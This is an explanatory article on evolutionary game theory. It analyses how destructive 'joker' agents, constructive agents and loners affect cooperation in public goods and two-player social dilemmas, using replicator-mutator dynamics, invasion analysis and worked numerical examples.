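# Destructive and constructive third strategies in evolutionary social dilemmas

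## What are destructive and constructive strategies, and how is their effect worked out?

Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which a behavior spreads when it earns more than the alternatives. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price brought it to wide notice in 1973 with a study of animal conflict. Social scientists and philosophers later took it up because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains, the "evolution" can be a change in beliefs and norms as well as genes. One of the field's oldest puzzles is why cooperators persist when they give something up to benefit a group or a partner, while defectors take the benefit without contributing. Destructive and constructive strategies add a third type of individual, who stays out of the joint undertaking and neither contributes nor free-rides, but whose presence lowers (destructive)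 or raises (constructive) everyone else's payoff from it.

Suppose five households share an irrigation channel. Each can contribute one unit of work, which yields three units of benefit shared equally among everyone who uses the water, whether or not they worked. If all five work, each receives 3 and nets 2. If one household takes water without working, the four contributions yield 12, so each household receives 2.4. The four workers net 1.4 each, and the free-rider nets 2.4. Suppose instead that the fifth household takes no water but damages a sluice, reducing the others' total benefit by 0.4. The four workers then share 11.6 and net 1.9 each. If it had repaired a sluice instead, adding 0.4 to the total, they would net 2.1 each.

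The vandal hurts the workers less than the free-rider did, because a vandal takes no share. The damage also falls on everyone alike, so it doesn't change the gap between workers and free-riders. In a group of two workers, two free-riders and a vandal, the workers net 0.4 and the free-riders 1.4; without the damage they would net 0.5 and 1.5. Even so, Arenas, Camacho and colleagues (2011) found in *The Joker effect* that such agents can set off recurring bursts of cooperation in a population that plays in groups. Khatun, Shen and colleagues (2024) found no such help in *Stability of pairwise social dilemma games*, where individuals meet in pairs. How does indiscriminate harm or benefit from outside the game affect cooperators and defectors, and which features of a model determine the effect?

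### The four two-player dilemmas

In the simplest setting, two people meet once and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators earn R each, and two defectors earn P each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns T and the cooperator earns S. Khatun and colleagues describe such a game by two "dilemma strengths", which they link to greed and fear. The greed term, Dg = T − R, is the gain from defecting on a cooperator. The fear term, Dr = P − S, is the loss from cooperating with a defector. With R fixed at 1 and P at 0, these two numbers determine T and S. Each row below gives the payoff of the player named on the left.

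| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | −Dr |
| Defector | 1 + Dg | 0 |

A game from Sigmund's *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory* (2011) fits this form. Two players decide independently whether to pay 5 dollars to give the other 15 dollars. If both give, each gains 10. If only one gives, the giver loses 5 and the other gains 15. If neither gives, both get nothing. Dividing the payoffs by ten gives Dg = 0.5 and Dr = 0.5. Each player earns more by withholding the gift, whatever the other does, so both withhold and miss the 10 dollars each would have gained if both had given.

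In a large population where people meet at random and a share x of them cooperates, a defector gains Dg over a cooperator in a fraction x of all meetings and Dr in the rest. The average advantage of defecting is therefore

P_D − P_C = Dg·x + Dr·(1 − x),

where P_C and P_D stand for the average payoffs of the two types. The signs of Dg and Dr settle the outcome, and they give four games.

| Game | Dg | Dr | Outcome with two strategies |
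|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | positive | positive | everyone defects |
| Chicken (or snowdrift) | positive | negative | a stable mixture with a share Dr/(Dr − Dg) of cooperators |
| Stag hunt | negative | positive | everyone cooperates or everyone defects, depending on the start |
| Harmony | negative | negative | everyone cooperates |

In chicken, each behaviour does better when it is rare. The standard biological version is Maynard Smith and Price's Hawk-Dove game, in which hawks escalate a fight over a prize and doves retreat. Hawks do well against doves but injure one another, and the population settles where the share of hawks equals the value of the prize divided by the payoff lost to an injury. A prize worth 2 and an injury that takes away 4 correspond to Dg = 0.5 and Dr = −0.5, and half the population are hawks. The stag hunt is named after hunters who can bring down a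 stag only together and who do better to chase hares if they expect no help. Harmony is hardly a dilemma, since cooperating is the better choice against either type, but it completes the set and shows whether a third strategy can undermine cooperation that was previously secure.

*Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) ranks the prisoner's dilemma as the hardest of the four cases for cooperation in a large, well-mixed population, and treats the public goods game as its many-player version.

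### The public goods game

A public goods game, such as the irrigation channel, has n players. A cooperator contributes 1 and a defector contributes nothing. The contributions are multiplied by a factor r and shared equally among the participants. When all n take part, each contributor gets back r/n of their own contribution. If r is smaller than n, they therefore lose 1 − r/n by contributing, whatever the others do. If r is larger than 1, the group as a whole gains r − 1 from each contribution. So when 1 < r < n, each player earns more by defecting, even though everyone earns more if all cooperate than if all defect. With n = 5 and r = 3, the values Arenas and colleagues use for their illustrations, contributing lowers a player's own payoff by 0.4, but five contributors net 2 each while five defectors net nothing.

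The two kinds of game overlap when n = 2. In a two-player public goods game with r = 1.5, two cooperators get 0.5 each, while a lone defector gets 0.75 and the cooperator it faces gets −0.25. Doubling these payoffs gives R = 1, T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, the same values as in Sigmund's gift game. Every two-player public goods game with 1 < r < 2 is a prisoner's dilemma in which Dg and Dr are equal.

### From payoffs to populations

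The replicator equation turns payoffs into a prediction about the future of a population. It makes the share of a strategy grow in proportion to the difference between its payoff and the population average. For cooperators,

dx/dt = x(P_C − P̄),

where P̄ is the average payoff of the whole population, and the same rule holds for every other strategy. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, trace the equation to a paper of 1978, though it had appeared earlier in population genetics and in the study of chemical networks. It assumes a population so large that chance plays no part, and in the models considered here everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Nobody in it needs to reason about the game. One learning rule that leads to the equation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is plain imitation: a player picks another at random, compares payoffs,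 and if the other earned more copies that player's behaviour with a probability proportional to the difference.

In a stag hunt with Dg = −0.5 and Dr = 0.5, for example, cooperators earn 1 from each other and −0.5 from defectors. If x is the share of cooperators, they earn 1.5x − 0.5 on average, while defectors earn 0.5x. When 60% of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 0.4, defectors 0.3 and the population as a whole 0.36, so the share of cooperators rises at a rate of 0.6 × (0.4 − 0.36) = 0.024 per unit of time. When only 40% cooperate, cooperators earn 0.1 and defectors 0.2, and the share of cooperators falls at the same rate. At exactly one half, both types earn 0.25 and the shares stay constant, but any small disturbance moves the population towards full cooperation or full defection. *On the number of equilibria of the replicator-mutator dynamics* (Chen, Deng and colleagues,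 2023) derives the same general formula for this threshold, Dr/(Dr − Dg), for these games.

A state at which the shares stop changing is a rest point. It is stable if a population that starts close to it stays close and eventually returns to it. In the example, universal cooperation and universal defection are stable and the even mixture is not. A state's basin of attraction is the set of starting mixtures from which the population ends in that state. Here each stable state's basin covers half of the possible starting points. If the loss from cooperating with a defector shrinks to Dr = 0.2, the stable states remain the same, but the threshold drops to 2/7 and the basin of cooperation grows to about 71% of the starting points.

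Invasion is the spread of a rare strategy in a population made up of another. To test for it, one compares what a single newcomer earns among the residents with what the residents earn among themselves. In a two-player dilemma, defectors can invade cooperators if Dg is positive, and cooperators can invade defectors if Dr is negative. The four games are the four possible results of these two tests. When neither type can invade the other, as in the stag hunt, newcomers may still succeed if they make up a large enough share of the population. Hofbauer and Sigmund call this threshold the invasion barrier.

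When a newcomer and a resident earn the same against residents, the resident strategy resists invasion if it earns more against newcomers than the newcomer does. Such a tie occurs between defectors and destructive agents, because defectors earn 0 against each other and a destructive agent in the original model always earns 0.

### Mutation

The replicator equation has a limitation that matters a good deal for cycles. A strategy that is absent can never appear, because there is nobody to imitate. Arenas and colleagues therefore add mutation, meaning that individuals switch strategy at random at a small rate μ. With three strategies, the equation for cooperators becomes

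dx/dt = x(P_C − P̄) + μ(1 − 3x).

The added term accounts for mutation. Cooperators turn into each of the other two types at rate μ, which removes 2μx, and members of the other types turn into cooperators at the same rate, which adds μ(1 − x). The sum is μ(1 − 3x). Mutation pushes each type's share towards one third and keeps a small number of every type in the population. Adding this term gives the replicator-mutator equation.

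With two strategies, as in the stag hunt above, the mutation term is μ(1 − 2x), and a mutation rate of 0.005 has little effect. The state of universal defection becomes one with about 1% cooperators, and the threshold remains at one half. Above μ = 0.125, random switching outweighs selection, so both stable states vanish and the population settles at an even mixture wherever it starts. Results that depend on mutation therefore need to be reported with the mutation rate.

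The results also depend on how the modeller introduces mutation. Chen and colleagues attach it to reproduction, so more successful types produce more mutants. With P = 0, a population of defectors earns nothing and produces no mutants, so universal defection remains a rest point at any mutation rate. In Arenas and colleagues' model, mutants appear regardless of payoff, so no population can consist of one type for long.

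### Reading the triangle

With two strategies, every possible population is a point on a line from 0 to 1. With three, the shares x, y and z add up to 1, and every population is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents a population of only one type, and each edge represents populations without one of the types. The closer a point is to a corner, the larger the share of that corner's type. As the shares change according to the replicator equation, the point moves along a path called a trajectory.

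The edges of the triangle determine much of the dynamics. Each edge is a contest between two strategies, and the invasion tests give the direction of movement near its ends. A corner that no other type can invade is stable. A corner that one type can invade, while the other dies out there, is a saddle, which trajectories approach along one edge and leave along another. If all three corners are saddles and the arrows run around the triangle in one direction, the game is structured like rock-paper-scissors, with each type replaced by the next.

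In that case, we cannot tell from the edges alone what happens inside the triangle. Trajectories may spiral inwards to a stable mixture, circle forever at a distance fixed by the starting point, or spiral outwards towards the edges. They may also approach a limit cycle, a repeating oscillation of fixed size that attracts nearby trajectories. Hofbauer and Sigmund report a theorem that rules out limit cycles for the replicator equation when three strategies interact in pairs. A three-strategy model with a limit cycle must therefore include something else, such as mutation or larger groups. With four strategies, the triangle becomes a solid with four corners. Periodic attractors exist there, simulations show chaos, and a complete classification of the possible patterns seems out of reach.

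### Two numbers for a non-participant

A non-participant neither contributes nor takes a share, so two numbers are enough to describe one: its own payoff, a, and its effect on others, e. This effect is the same for cooperators and defectors.

Arenas and colleagues' destructive agent, which they named the joker, has a = 0 and e = −h, where h is the harm. In *Constructive agents nullify the ability of destructive agents to foster cooperation*, Dong, He and colleagues (2024) added a constructive agent to the same public goods game, with a = 0 and e = +b, where b is the benefit. The loner, a much older strategy in this literature, has a positive a and e = 0. Requejo, Camacho and colleagues (2012), in *Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents*, describe loners as individuals who take a fixed benefit instead of playing the game. Khatun and colleagues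 also let destructive and constructive agents earn something for themselves, with a, h and b each at least 0 and below 1.

The words "destructive" and "constructive" describe effects on payoffs, not motives. A non-participant's effect on others (e) and its own payoff (a) can each be positive or negative, regardless of the other's sign. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, let both range from −1 to 1 and give everyday examples. A patient who leaves public healthcare for a private clinic relieves overcrowding, so e is positive, but may gain from better care or lose through higher fees, so a can have either sign. An influential member who leaves a knowledge-sharing group takes expertise away, so e is negative, and may gain prestige or lose chances to collaborate.

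In the two-player games, the third type adds a row and a column to the payoff table.

| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against a non-participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | −Dr | e |
| Defector | 1 + Dg | 0 | e |
| Non-participant | a | a | a |

Because P is 0 and R is 1, a = 0.3 means that leaving the game is worth 30% of what players gain by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that adding the same constant to every entry in a column leaves the replicator equation unchanged. Subtracting a from the last column turns its entries into e − a, e − a and 0, so only the difference between e and a matters in encounters with non-participants. A benefactor who gives others 0.2 and earns 0.5 therefore has the same last column as a vandal who earns nothing and takes 0.3 from others, although the two still differ in the first two columns.

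In the public goods game, the participants divide the effect among themselves. If a group of n contains m cooperators and k non-participants, a defector earns

(r·m + e·k)/(n − k),

a cooperator earns 1 less, and a non-participant earns a. Non-participants thus act on the others in two ways, through e and by reducing the number of people who share the return.

Modellers also have to decide what happens to a participant who has nobody to play with. Arenas and colleagues let a lone cooperator invest anyway and keep the entire return, which gives a payoff of r − 1 + (n − 1)e. Song and colleagues cancel the game and give the lone participant the outside payoff a.

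The papers' notation for these quantities overlaps, and d means different things in different papers. The table shows how the notations correspond. Throughout, x and y are the shares of cooperators and defectors, z is the share of destructive agents, and w is the share of constructive agents.

| Quantity | Letter | Arenas and colleagues; Requejo and colleagues | Khatun and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
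|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-participant's own payoff | a | 0 | d | 0 | σ1 |
| Harm done by a destructive agent | h | d | d1 | d1 | σ2, if negative |
| Benefit given by a constructive agent | b | none | d2 | d2 | σ2, if positive |
| Share of destructive agents | z | z | z | w | none |
| Share of constructive agents | w | none | w | z | none |

*Chimera states in a network-organized public goods game with destructive agents* (2016) extends the joker game to networks and keeps the notation d for the harm done by destructive agents and z for their share.

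## How can agents who only destroy bring cooperation back in a public goods game?

In the model by Arenas and colleagues, cooperation returns because destructive agents, called jokers, displace defectors, and cooperators then displace jokers. Defectors cannot respond to a joker by starting to contribute, because each player's strategy is fixed before the groups form and nobody remembers earlier rounds. The model therefore differs from the examples they give of a common enemy uniting rivals, which include wartime alliances and birds that cooperate more when predators are nearby. Another example is the villain of the 2008 film *The Dark Knight*, after whom they named the joker and whose pointless destruction drives even the mob to side with honest citizens.

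### Payoffs in a group

Each game draws n players at random from the population. Suppose m of them are cooperators and j are jokers, which leaves S = n − j participants to share the public good. (This S is a number of people, unrelated to the payoff S in the two-player games.) With e = −h and a = 0, the general payoff formula for the public goods game becomes:

- defector: (r·m − h·j)/S
- cooperator: (r·m − h·j)/S − 1
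- joker: 0

Arenas and colleagues' standard example has n = 5, r = 3 and h = 0.4. In a group of two cooperators, one defector and two jokers, the three participants share 6 − 0.8 = 5.2. The defector earns 1.73, each cooperator 0.73 and each joker nothing. In a group of four defectors and one joker, each defector earns −0.1, so the joker, with a payoff of zero, does best. Jokers gain nothing from the damage, and they spread only when the others' average payoff is negative.

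### Which types can invade which

The table compares a single newcomer's payoff with the residents' payoff in a very large population. The numbers in brackets are for the standard example.

| Newcomer | Residents | Newcomer earns | Residents earn | Does the newcomer spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | Cooperators | r − r/n (2.4) | r − 1 (2) | yes |
| Cooperator | Defectors | r/n − 1 (−0.4) | 0 | no |
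| Joker | Cooperators | 0 | r − 1 (2) | no |
| Cooperator | Jokers | r − 1 − (n − 1)h (0.4) | 0 | yes, if this payoff is positive |
| Defector | Jokers | −(n − 1)h (−1.6) | 0 | no |
| Joker | Defectors | 0 | just below 0 | yes, slowly |

Explaining the last row requires a finite population. With one joker among M − 1 defectors, the joker is in a given defector's group with probability (n − 1)/(M − 1), in which case it reduces that defector's payoff by h/(n − 1). The defectors' average payoff is therefore −h/(M − 1), which is negative but close to zero when M is large.

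Five of the six results hold throughout the range 1 < r < n in a large population. The remaining one, whether a cooperator can invade jokers, depends on whether

r > 1 + (n − 1)h.

A lone cooperator among n − 1 jokers contributes 1, receives the whole return r and bears all the damage, (n − 1)h, where h is the damage each joker does. If the cooperator still profits, which requires h < (r − 1)/(n − 1), then cooperators invade jokers, jokers invade defectors and defectors invade cooperators, as in rock-paper-scissors. The threshold for h is 0.5 in the standard example. It is always below 1 because r is smaller than n, so the cycle requires each joker to destroy less than a contribution costs. The argument also assumes that a cooperator can still invest and collect the return when everyone else in the group is a joker.

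Above the threshold, cooperators and jokers each resist invasion by the other. With h = 0.6, a lone cooperator among four jokers earns −0.4 and dies out. In a population of only cooperators and jokers, though, cooperators would spread from a starting share of only about 7%, the point at which their average payoff reaches zero. Arenas and colleagues call this region joker-cooperator bistability, but with all three types present and no mutation, the population ends up made of jokers. Defectors invade any population of cooperators, jokers invade the defectors, and by then cooperators are too rare to return.

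In a finite population of size M, there is a third region, r < 1 + h/(M − 1), where jokers can invade even cooperators because a single joker does enough damage to push the cooperators' average payoff below zero. In a population of 100 with r = 3, h would have to exceed 198. As M grows, the boundary falls towards r = 1 and the region disappears.

### Staying out and doing harm

Jokers can make contributing worthwhile by staying out of the game, because this leaves fewer participants. The harm they do also lowers defectors' payoffs, which lets jokers become common enough for the reduction in group size to matter.

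The first channel lowers the gain from defecting, which is 1 − r/n when all n players take part and 1 − r/S when only S do. With r = 3, a player who switches to defecting gains 0.4 in a group of five participants, gains nothing in a group of three and loses 0.5 in a group of two. Defectors still earn 1 more than the cooperators in their group, whatever its size. But cooperators always have at least one contributor in their group, because they contribute themselves, and in small groups they get back more from their own contribution than they put in.

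Jokers make small groups common. Each of the other n − 1 places in a participant's group goes to another participant with probability 1 − z. Averaging 1/S over all possible groups gives (1 − zⁿ)/(n(1 − z)), so the average advantage of defecting is

P_D − P_C = 1 − (r/n)(1 − zⁿ)/(1 − z).

Neither the harm h, which lowers both payoffs equally, nor the number of cooperators appears in this formula. Only the jokers' share z matters, and the same number of harmless abstainers would have the same effect. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001), in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, had already found that with loners, the game stops being a dilemma once the number of participants falls below r.

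The formula becomes easier to read with an effective group size,

g = n(1 − z)/(1 − zⁿ),

which is the harmonic mean of the number of participants in a participant's group. It falls from n when there are no jokers to 1 when almost everyone is a joker. The advantage of defecting is then 1 − r/g, so cooperators do better than defectors whenever g is below r.

The second channel determines whether jokers spread. The number of jokers per participant averages n/g − 1, so each participant loses h(n/g − 1) to damage. On the other side, each contribution gives the participants a net gain of r − 1. If f is the share of cooperators among the participants, the average participant earns

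(r − 1)f − h(n/g − 1).

Jokers earn zero, so their share grows when this expression is negative and shrinks when it is positive. For the standard example, the two channels give the following values.

| Share of jokers | Effective group size | Advantage of defecting | Harm per participant | Share of cooperators among participants above which jokers decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0% |
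| 20% | 4.0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 40.7% | 3.0 | 0 | 0.27 | 13% |
| 60% | 2.2 | −0.38 | 0.52 | 26% |
| 80% | 1.5 | −1.02 | 0.94 | 47% |
| nearly 100% | 1.0 | −2.00 | 1.60 | 80% |

The table shows one full cycle. In a population of cooperators with few jokers, defecting yields 0.4 more than cooperating, so defectors take over. Once cooperators make up only a few percent of the participants, there is too little public good to offset the damage from jokers, and jokers spread. When jokers pass about 41% of the population, cooperators begin to do better than defectors. Both still do worse than jokers because of the damage, so at first cooperators only decline more slowly than defectors. Eventually most of the few remaining participants are cooperators. When cooperators exceed 80% of the participants, the average participant has a higher payoff than a joker, and the population fills with cooperators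 again.

The final entry in the table also shows why there is an upper limit on harm. Near a population of jokers, the required share of cooperators among the participants is h(n − 1)/(r − 1). If h exceeds 0.5 in the example, this share exceeds 100%, so a few cooperators cannot start a recovery even when no defectors remain.

If h is zero, the first channel still works but the second fails. Jokers then earn the same as defectors when there are no cooperators, and less than the average participant when there are cooperators, so their share of the population never grows. Arenas and colleagues found that the population then settles with no cooperators and a majority of defectors. Harm therefore helps cooperation only indirectly, by removing enough participants.

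### The point where all three types balance

All three types earn the same at only one mixture. Cooperators and defectors earn the same when g = r, or equivalently when

1 + z + z² + … + zⁿ⁻¹ = n/r.

The left side rises steadily from 1 to n, so exactly one value of z between 0 and 1 satisfies the equation. Participants and jokers earn the same when the average participant earns zero. Putting g = r into that condition gives the cooperators' share of the participants:

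f₀ = h(n − r)/(r(r − 1)).

For n = 5, r = 3 and h = 0.4, the first equation gives z = 0.407 and the second gives f₀ = 0.133, so the population consists of 7.9% cooperators, 51.4% defectors and 40.7% jokers. Arenas and colleagues neglect zⁿ, which gives the approximation z ≈ 1 − r/n and x ≈ h(1 − r/n)/(r − 1). Here it yields 40% jokers and 8% cooperators, close to the exact values. The approximation is less accurate when r is small. With n = 5 and r = 1.2, it gives 76% jokers instead of the exact 91%.

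Two consequences of the formula for f₀ don't appear in the paper. First, more harm means more cooperators at the balance point, but the limit on harm also limits this increase. With n = 5 and r = 3, f₀ stays below one sixth, and cooperators stay below 10% of the whole population, for every value of h that permits the cycle. Second, a more productive public good lowers the cooperators' share. Raising r from 3 to 4 in the standard example reduces it from 7.9% to 2.7% of the population. Defectors lose their advantage over cooperators once the effective group size falls to r, and it takes fewer jokers to reach that point when r is higher. Fewer jokers do less damage, so fewer cooperators are enough to offset it.

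### Why the population moves away from balance

A population exactly at this mixture would stay there, but any small disturbance grows. Suppose the jokers' share rises slightly above 40.7%. The damage from more jokers is then divided among fewer participants, so each participant loses more and the jokers spread further. Cooperators also do slightly better than defectors, so their share of the participants, still only about 13%, starts to rise. This eventually reverses the jokers' growth, but by then the population is further from balance than at the start, and it overshoots on the other side. Loners' growth does not reinforce itself in this way, because their outside payoff stays the same however many of them there are.

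Two equations describe the whole process without mutation. Hauert and colleagues used the same pair of variables, f and z, for loners. For jokers they give

df/dt = −f(1 − f)(1 − r/g),

dz/dt = z(1 − z)[h(n/g − 1) − (r − 1)f].

Near the balance point of the standard example, solutions of these equations spiral outward. One turn takes about 24 units of time, during which a small disturbance grows almost twentyfold. The growth rate is proportional to h, so the harm that lets jokers replace defectors also makes the balance point unstable.

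Arenas and colleagues proved that the balance point repels trajectories for n = 2, and showed it approximately for n > 3 by dropping the zⁿ term. (A 2 in the preprint's matrix for larger groups should be a 1, but this doesn't change the sign of the result.) Their proof leaves out n = 3 and is least reliable for small r. They concluded that trajectories must approach the edges of the triangle, because the balance point is unstable and the three corners are saddles. This doesn't quite follow for groups of more than two, because a limit cycle could in principle lie between the balance point and the edges.

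The two equations allow a proof that covers every group size and also excludes such a cycle. Define

V = (r − 1)[f₀ ln f + (1 − f₀) ln(1 − f)] + ∫ (1 − r/g)/(z(1 − z)) dz.

This quantity has its maximum at the balance point and falls without limit towards the edges. Its lines of equal value are closed loops around the balance point, like contour lines around a hill. Differentiating V along a trajectory and using the two equations, almost everything cancels and leaves

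dV/dt = −r·n·h(1/g − 1/r)².

The right side is never positive, so V never rises. The right side is zero only when g = r, and a trajectory away from the balance point crosses that line without stopping. For any population that starts away from the balance point, V is therefore lower after each loop, and the population gets arbitrarily close to the edges. It can never repeat a loop, so the model without mutation has no limit cycle. The proof works for any n of at least 2, as long as h is positive and small enough for a balance point to exist.

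When r > 1 + (n − 1)h, the edges form a closed circuit from cooperators to defectors to jokers and back. This circuit of saddles and connecting paths is called a heteroclinic cycle. The population approaches each corner in turn, stays near it for a while and moves on to the next. Each round takes it closer to the corners, where change is slower, so each round lasts longer. A nearly extinct type always recovers, but only because a type can make up as little as one in a trillion of an infinitely large population. In a real population, that type would die out and the cycle would end.

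### How mutation creates a limit cycle

Mutation keeps adding every type, so it pushes the population from the edges of the triangle into its interior, and the corners are no longer rest points. If the mutation rate μ is small, the balance point moves only slightly and still repels nearby populations.

Trajectories then cannot leave through the edges or settle at the only rest point. According to the Poincaré-Bendixson theorem, a trajectory that stays in a bounded part of a plane and doesn't approach a rest point must approach a closed loop. Arenas and colleagues used this theorem to show that a limit cycle exists. The theorem doesn't rule out several loops inside one another, but their numerical plots show a single one. In the plots for n = 5 and r = 3, the loop widens as the harm increases and as mutation becomes rarer, until it almost follows the edges. When the mutation rate is high enough,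 above roughly 0.01 in the standard example, the loop shrinks to a point and the population settles at a steady mixture.

The same change occurs in a simpler game that isolates the effect of mutation. Mobilia (2009), in *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations*, studied a game with three types in which the winner of each encounter gains 1 and the loser loses ε. Without mutation, the population spirals inwards when ε is below 1, circles at a constant distance when ε is exactly 1, and spirals out to the edges when ε is above 1. Mutation turns the outward spiral into a stable limit cycle if the mutation rate μ is below (ε − 1)/18, which is 0.0125 when ε = 1.225. The joker game has different payoffs and larger groups, but without mutation it also spirals outwards, like Mobilia's game with ε above 1.

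Arenas and colleagues let every type mutate into every other at the same rate, which is convenient but rarely realistic. Toupo and Strogatz (2015), in *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations*, tested how much this matters in the simpler rock-paper-scissors game. They found limit cycles under every mutation pattern they examined, including one in which a single type mutates into one other and no other mutations occur. They did not prove the result for all patterns or study jokers, but their findings make it less likely that the joker cycle depends on equal mutation rates.

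### How much cooperation the cycle produces

When jokers are present, cooperators regularly become the large majority for a time. Otherwise, the population would consist almost entirely of defectors, with a few cooperators supplied by mutation. Arenas and colleagues write that jokers promote cooperation in this sense. They describe periodic bursts of cooperation and take the small share of cooperators at the balance point as a sign that the bursts are short.

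The balance point is only indirect evidence, since the population never stays there. The lengths of the three stages can be estimated from the payoffs. In the standard example, defectors who make up 1% of a population of cooperators grow at a rate of about 0.4 per unit of time, and so do cooperators at the same share among jokers once the defectors have gone. Jokers at that share among defectors grow at a rate of only h·z = 0.004, a hundred times more slowly. Defectors lose almost nothing while jokers are rare, so jokers have almost no advantage until they are common. Requejo and colleagues saw the same delay in some of their finite-population simulations, where it prolonged the periods of defection.

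A rough integration of the equations with μ = 0.001 gives a cycle of about 115 time units. Cooperators are in the majority for around 14 of these, jokers for around 10 and defectors for most of the rest. During the burst of cooperation, almost everyone cooperates and earns close to 2, but the average payoff over the whole cycle is only about a tenth of that. This is still well above the payoff of nearly zero in a population of defectors.

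In this model, rarer mutation makes the bursts of cooperation peak higher but happen less often. When μ falls to 0.0001, the cooperative stage lengthens only to about 20 time units, because a type that grows exponentially needs little extra time to recover from a smaller share. The defectors' stage lengthens to more than 250 units, because the time jokers take to become common grows roughly in proportion to 1/√μ. Cooperators are then in the majority about 7% of the time, down from about 12%.

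## How does destroying differ from simply staying out?

Cooperators recover in the joker game because jokers leave fewer people in each group. Loners, who abstain without harming anyone, also reduce group size. Ten years before the joker paper, Hauert and colleagues studied a public goods game with loners and found that cooperation came back in cycles there too.

### The loner game

Hauert and colleagues took their example from Rousseau's stag hunt. A hunter can join the party and work, join it and slack, or go off alone after a hare. In the model, cooperators and defectors play the usual public goods game, while a loner collects a fixed payoff a, with 0 < a < r − 1. A loner therefore earns more than players in a group of only defectors, who get nothing, but less than players in a group of only cooperators, who get r − 1 each.

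The model also needs a rule for a participant whose n − 1 companions all turn out to be loners. Hauert and colleagues make this person act as a loner too and receive a. The average advantage of defecting is then

P_D − P_C = 1 + (r − 1)zⁿ⁻¹ − (r/n)(1 − zⁿ)/(1 − z),

where z is now the share of loners. Only the term (r − 1)zⁿ⁻¹ differs from the joker game. It cancels the profit that a lone cooperator makes there by investing and keeping the whole return. Without that profit, the smallest game is between two people, and a contributor in a pair gets back r/2 of each unit contributed. Abstention can therefore make cooperating worthwhile only if r is greater than 2.

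When r exceeds 2, the three types replace one another in a cycle. Defecting is the best choice when most people cooperate, and staying out is the best choice when most defect. When most stay out, the remaining groups are small and cooperators earn more on average than defectors, although defectors still earn more within every mixed group. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) identifies this as a case of Simpson's paradox and gives an example with two groups of ten and r = 5. In a group of eight cooperators and two defectors, the cooperators earn 3 each and the defectors 4. In a group of two cooperators and eight defectors, they earn 0 and 1. Across both groups, cooperators average 2.4 and defectors 1.6.

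With n = 5, r = 3 and a = 1, all three types earn the same when the population has about 46% loners, 27% cooperators and 27% defectors. A population that starts from any other mixture of the three circles this point and returns to its exact starting mixture after each loop. This happens because the share of loners and f, the cooperators' share of the participants, each rise or fall depending only on the other. Loners become more common whenever f is below a/(r − 1), which is one half here, and f rises whenever loners exceed 46% of the population. From this, Hauert and colleagues derived a quantity that stays constant along every path, as energy does in a frictionless pendulum. The starting point alone sets the size of the loop, and a disturbance permanently moves the population onto a different loop.

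If r is 2 or less, there is no balance point. A few cooperators among loners can start a short burst of cooperation, but everyone ends up as a loner again.

Over a full loop, each of the three types earns exactly a on average, so the public good leaves people no better off than if they had all hunted hares. The average value of f is a/(r − 1), so a more productive public good means a smaller proportion of cooperators among the participants, as it does at the balance point of the joker game. The longer analysis from 2001 shows that the average shares of the three types generally differ from those at the loner game's balance point, although the 2002 paper states that they are equal. On large loops, loners average more than their share at that point, because the population spends a long time in states where nearly everyone is a loner. A rare participant there almost always finds nobody to play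 with and earns a like everyone else, so the population changes very slowly.

### Giving loners and jokers the same balance point

Loners beat defectors because they earn something outside the game. Jokers earn nothing outside it and beat defectors by pushing the defectors' payoff below zero. A single loner in a population already has an advantage over defectors, whereas jokers have almost no advantage until they are common.

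Neither group of researchers put both mechanisms into one equation, but the payoffs make it easy to do. Suppose that a non-participant earns a, does harm h, and plays by the joker paper's rule, under which a lone cooperator keeps its investment's return. With g as the effective group size, the share of non-participants then changes at the rate

dz/dt = z(1 − z)[a + h(n/g − 1) − (r − 1)f].

In this equation, a joker is equivalent to a loner whose outside payoff grows with the number of jokers. In the standard joker example, that payoff is 0.267 at the balance point.

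A harmless loner with a fixed payoff of a = 0.267 has the same balance point as the joker. But when these loners make up 1% of a population of defectors, they grow at a rate of about 0.26 per unit of time, compared with 0.004 for jokers, so they skip the slow stage of the joker cycle.

The two populations also respond differently to a small disturbance. With the loner, the population circles the balance point at a constant distance, taking about 21 units of time for each turn, whereas with the joker it spirals outward. The quantity V from the analysis of the joker cycle explains this difference. It carries over to non-participants with an outside payoff if

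f₀ = [a + h(n/r − 1)]/(r − 1),

and as long as f₀ lies between 0 and 1, the formula for dV/dt stays exactly the same. The outside payoff a does not appear in it. That payoff helps to determine where the balance point lies, but only the harm makes the population move away from it. Because dV/dt is proportional to h, V stays constant when h is zero, and every path is a closed loop. This also settles a possible doubt about the comparison, since the original models treat lone participants differently. Loners circle under either rule, so the outward spiral is due to harm. What the rule does change is the range of r: when a lone cooperator can keep its return, loners produce cycles for every r between 1 and n, provided a is below r − 1.

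### Mutation separates the two games

Arenas and colleagues report that mutation turns the loner game's loops into a steady mixture of the three types, whereas the joker game settles into a limit cycle as long as mutation is rare. Mobilia's simpler rock-paper-scissors game shows why. Near its balance point, a disturbance grows at the rate

(ε − 1)/6 − 3μ,

where ε is again the loser's loss. The first term is the effect of selection and the second the effect of mutation. The loner game resembles the case ε = 1, in which selection neither enlarges nor shrinks the loops, so even the slightest mutation makes them shrink. In the joker game, mutation must first outweigh the outward push of selection.

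In a linear approximation, a disturbance shrinks by about 14% per turn for the matched loner (a = 0.267) when the mutation rate μ is 0.001. It therefore takes four or five turns to halve, and someone who watched the population for only a few turns might mistake it for a lasting cycle. The same mutation rate hardly slows the outward spiral caused by jokers.

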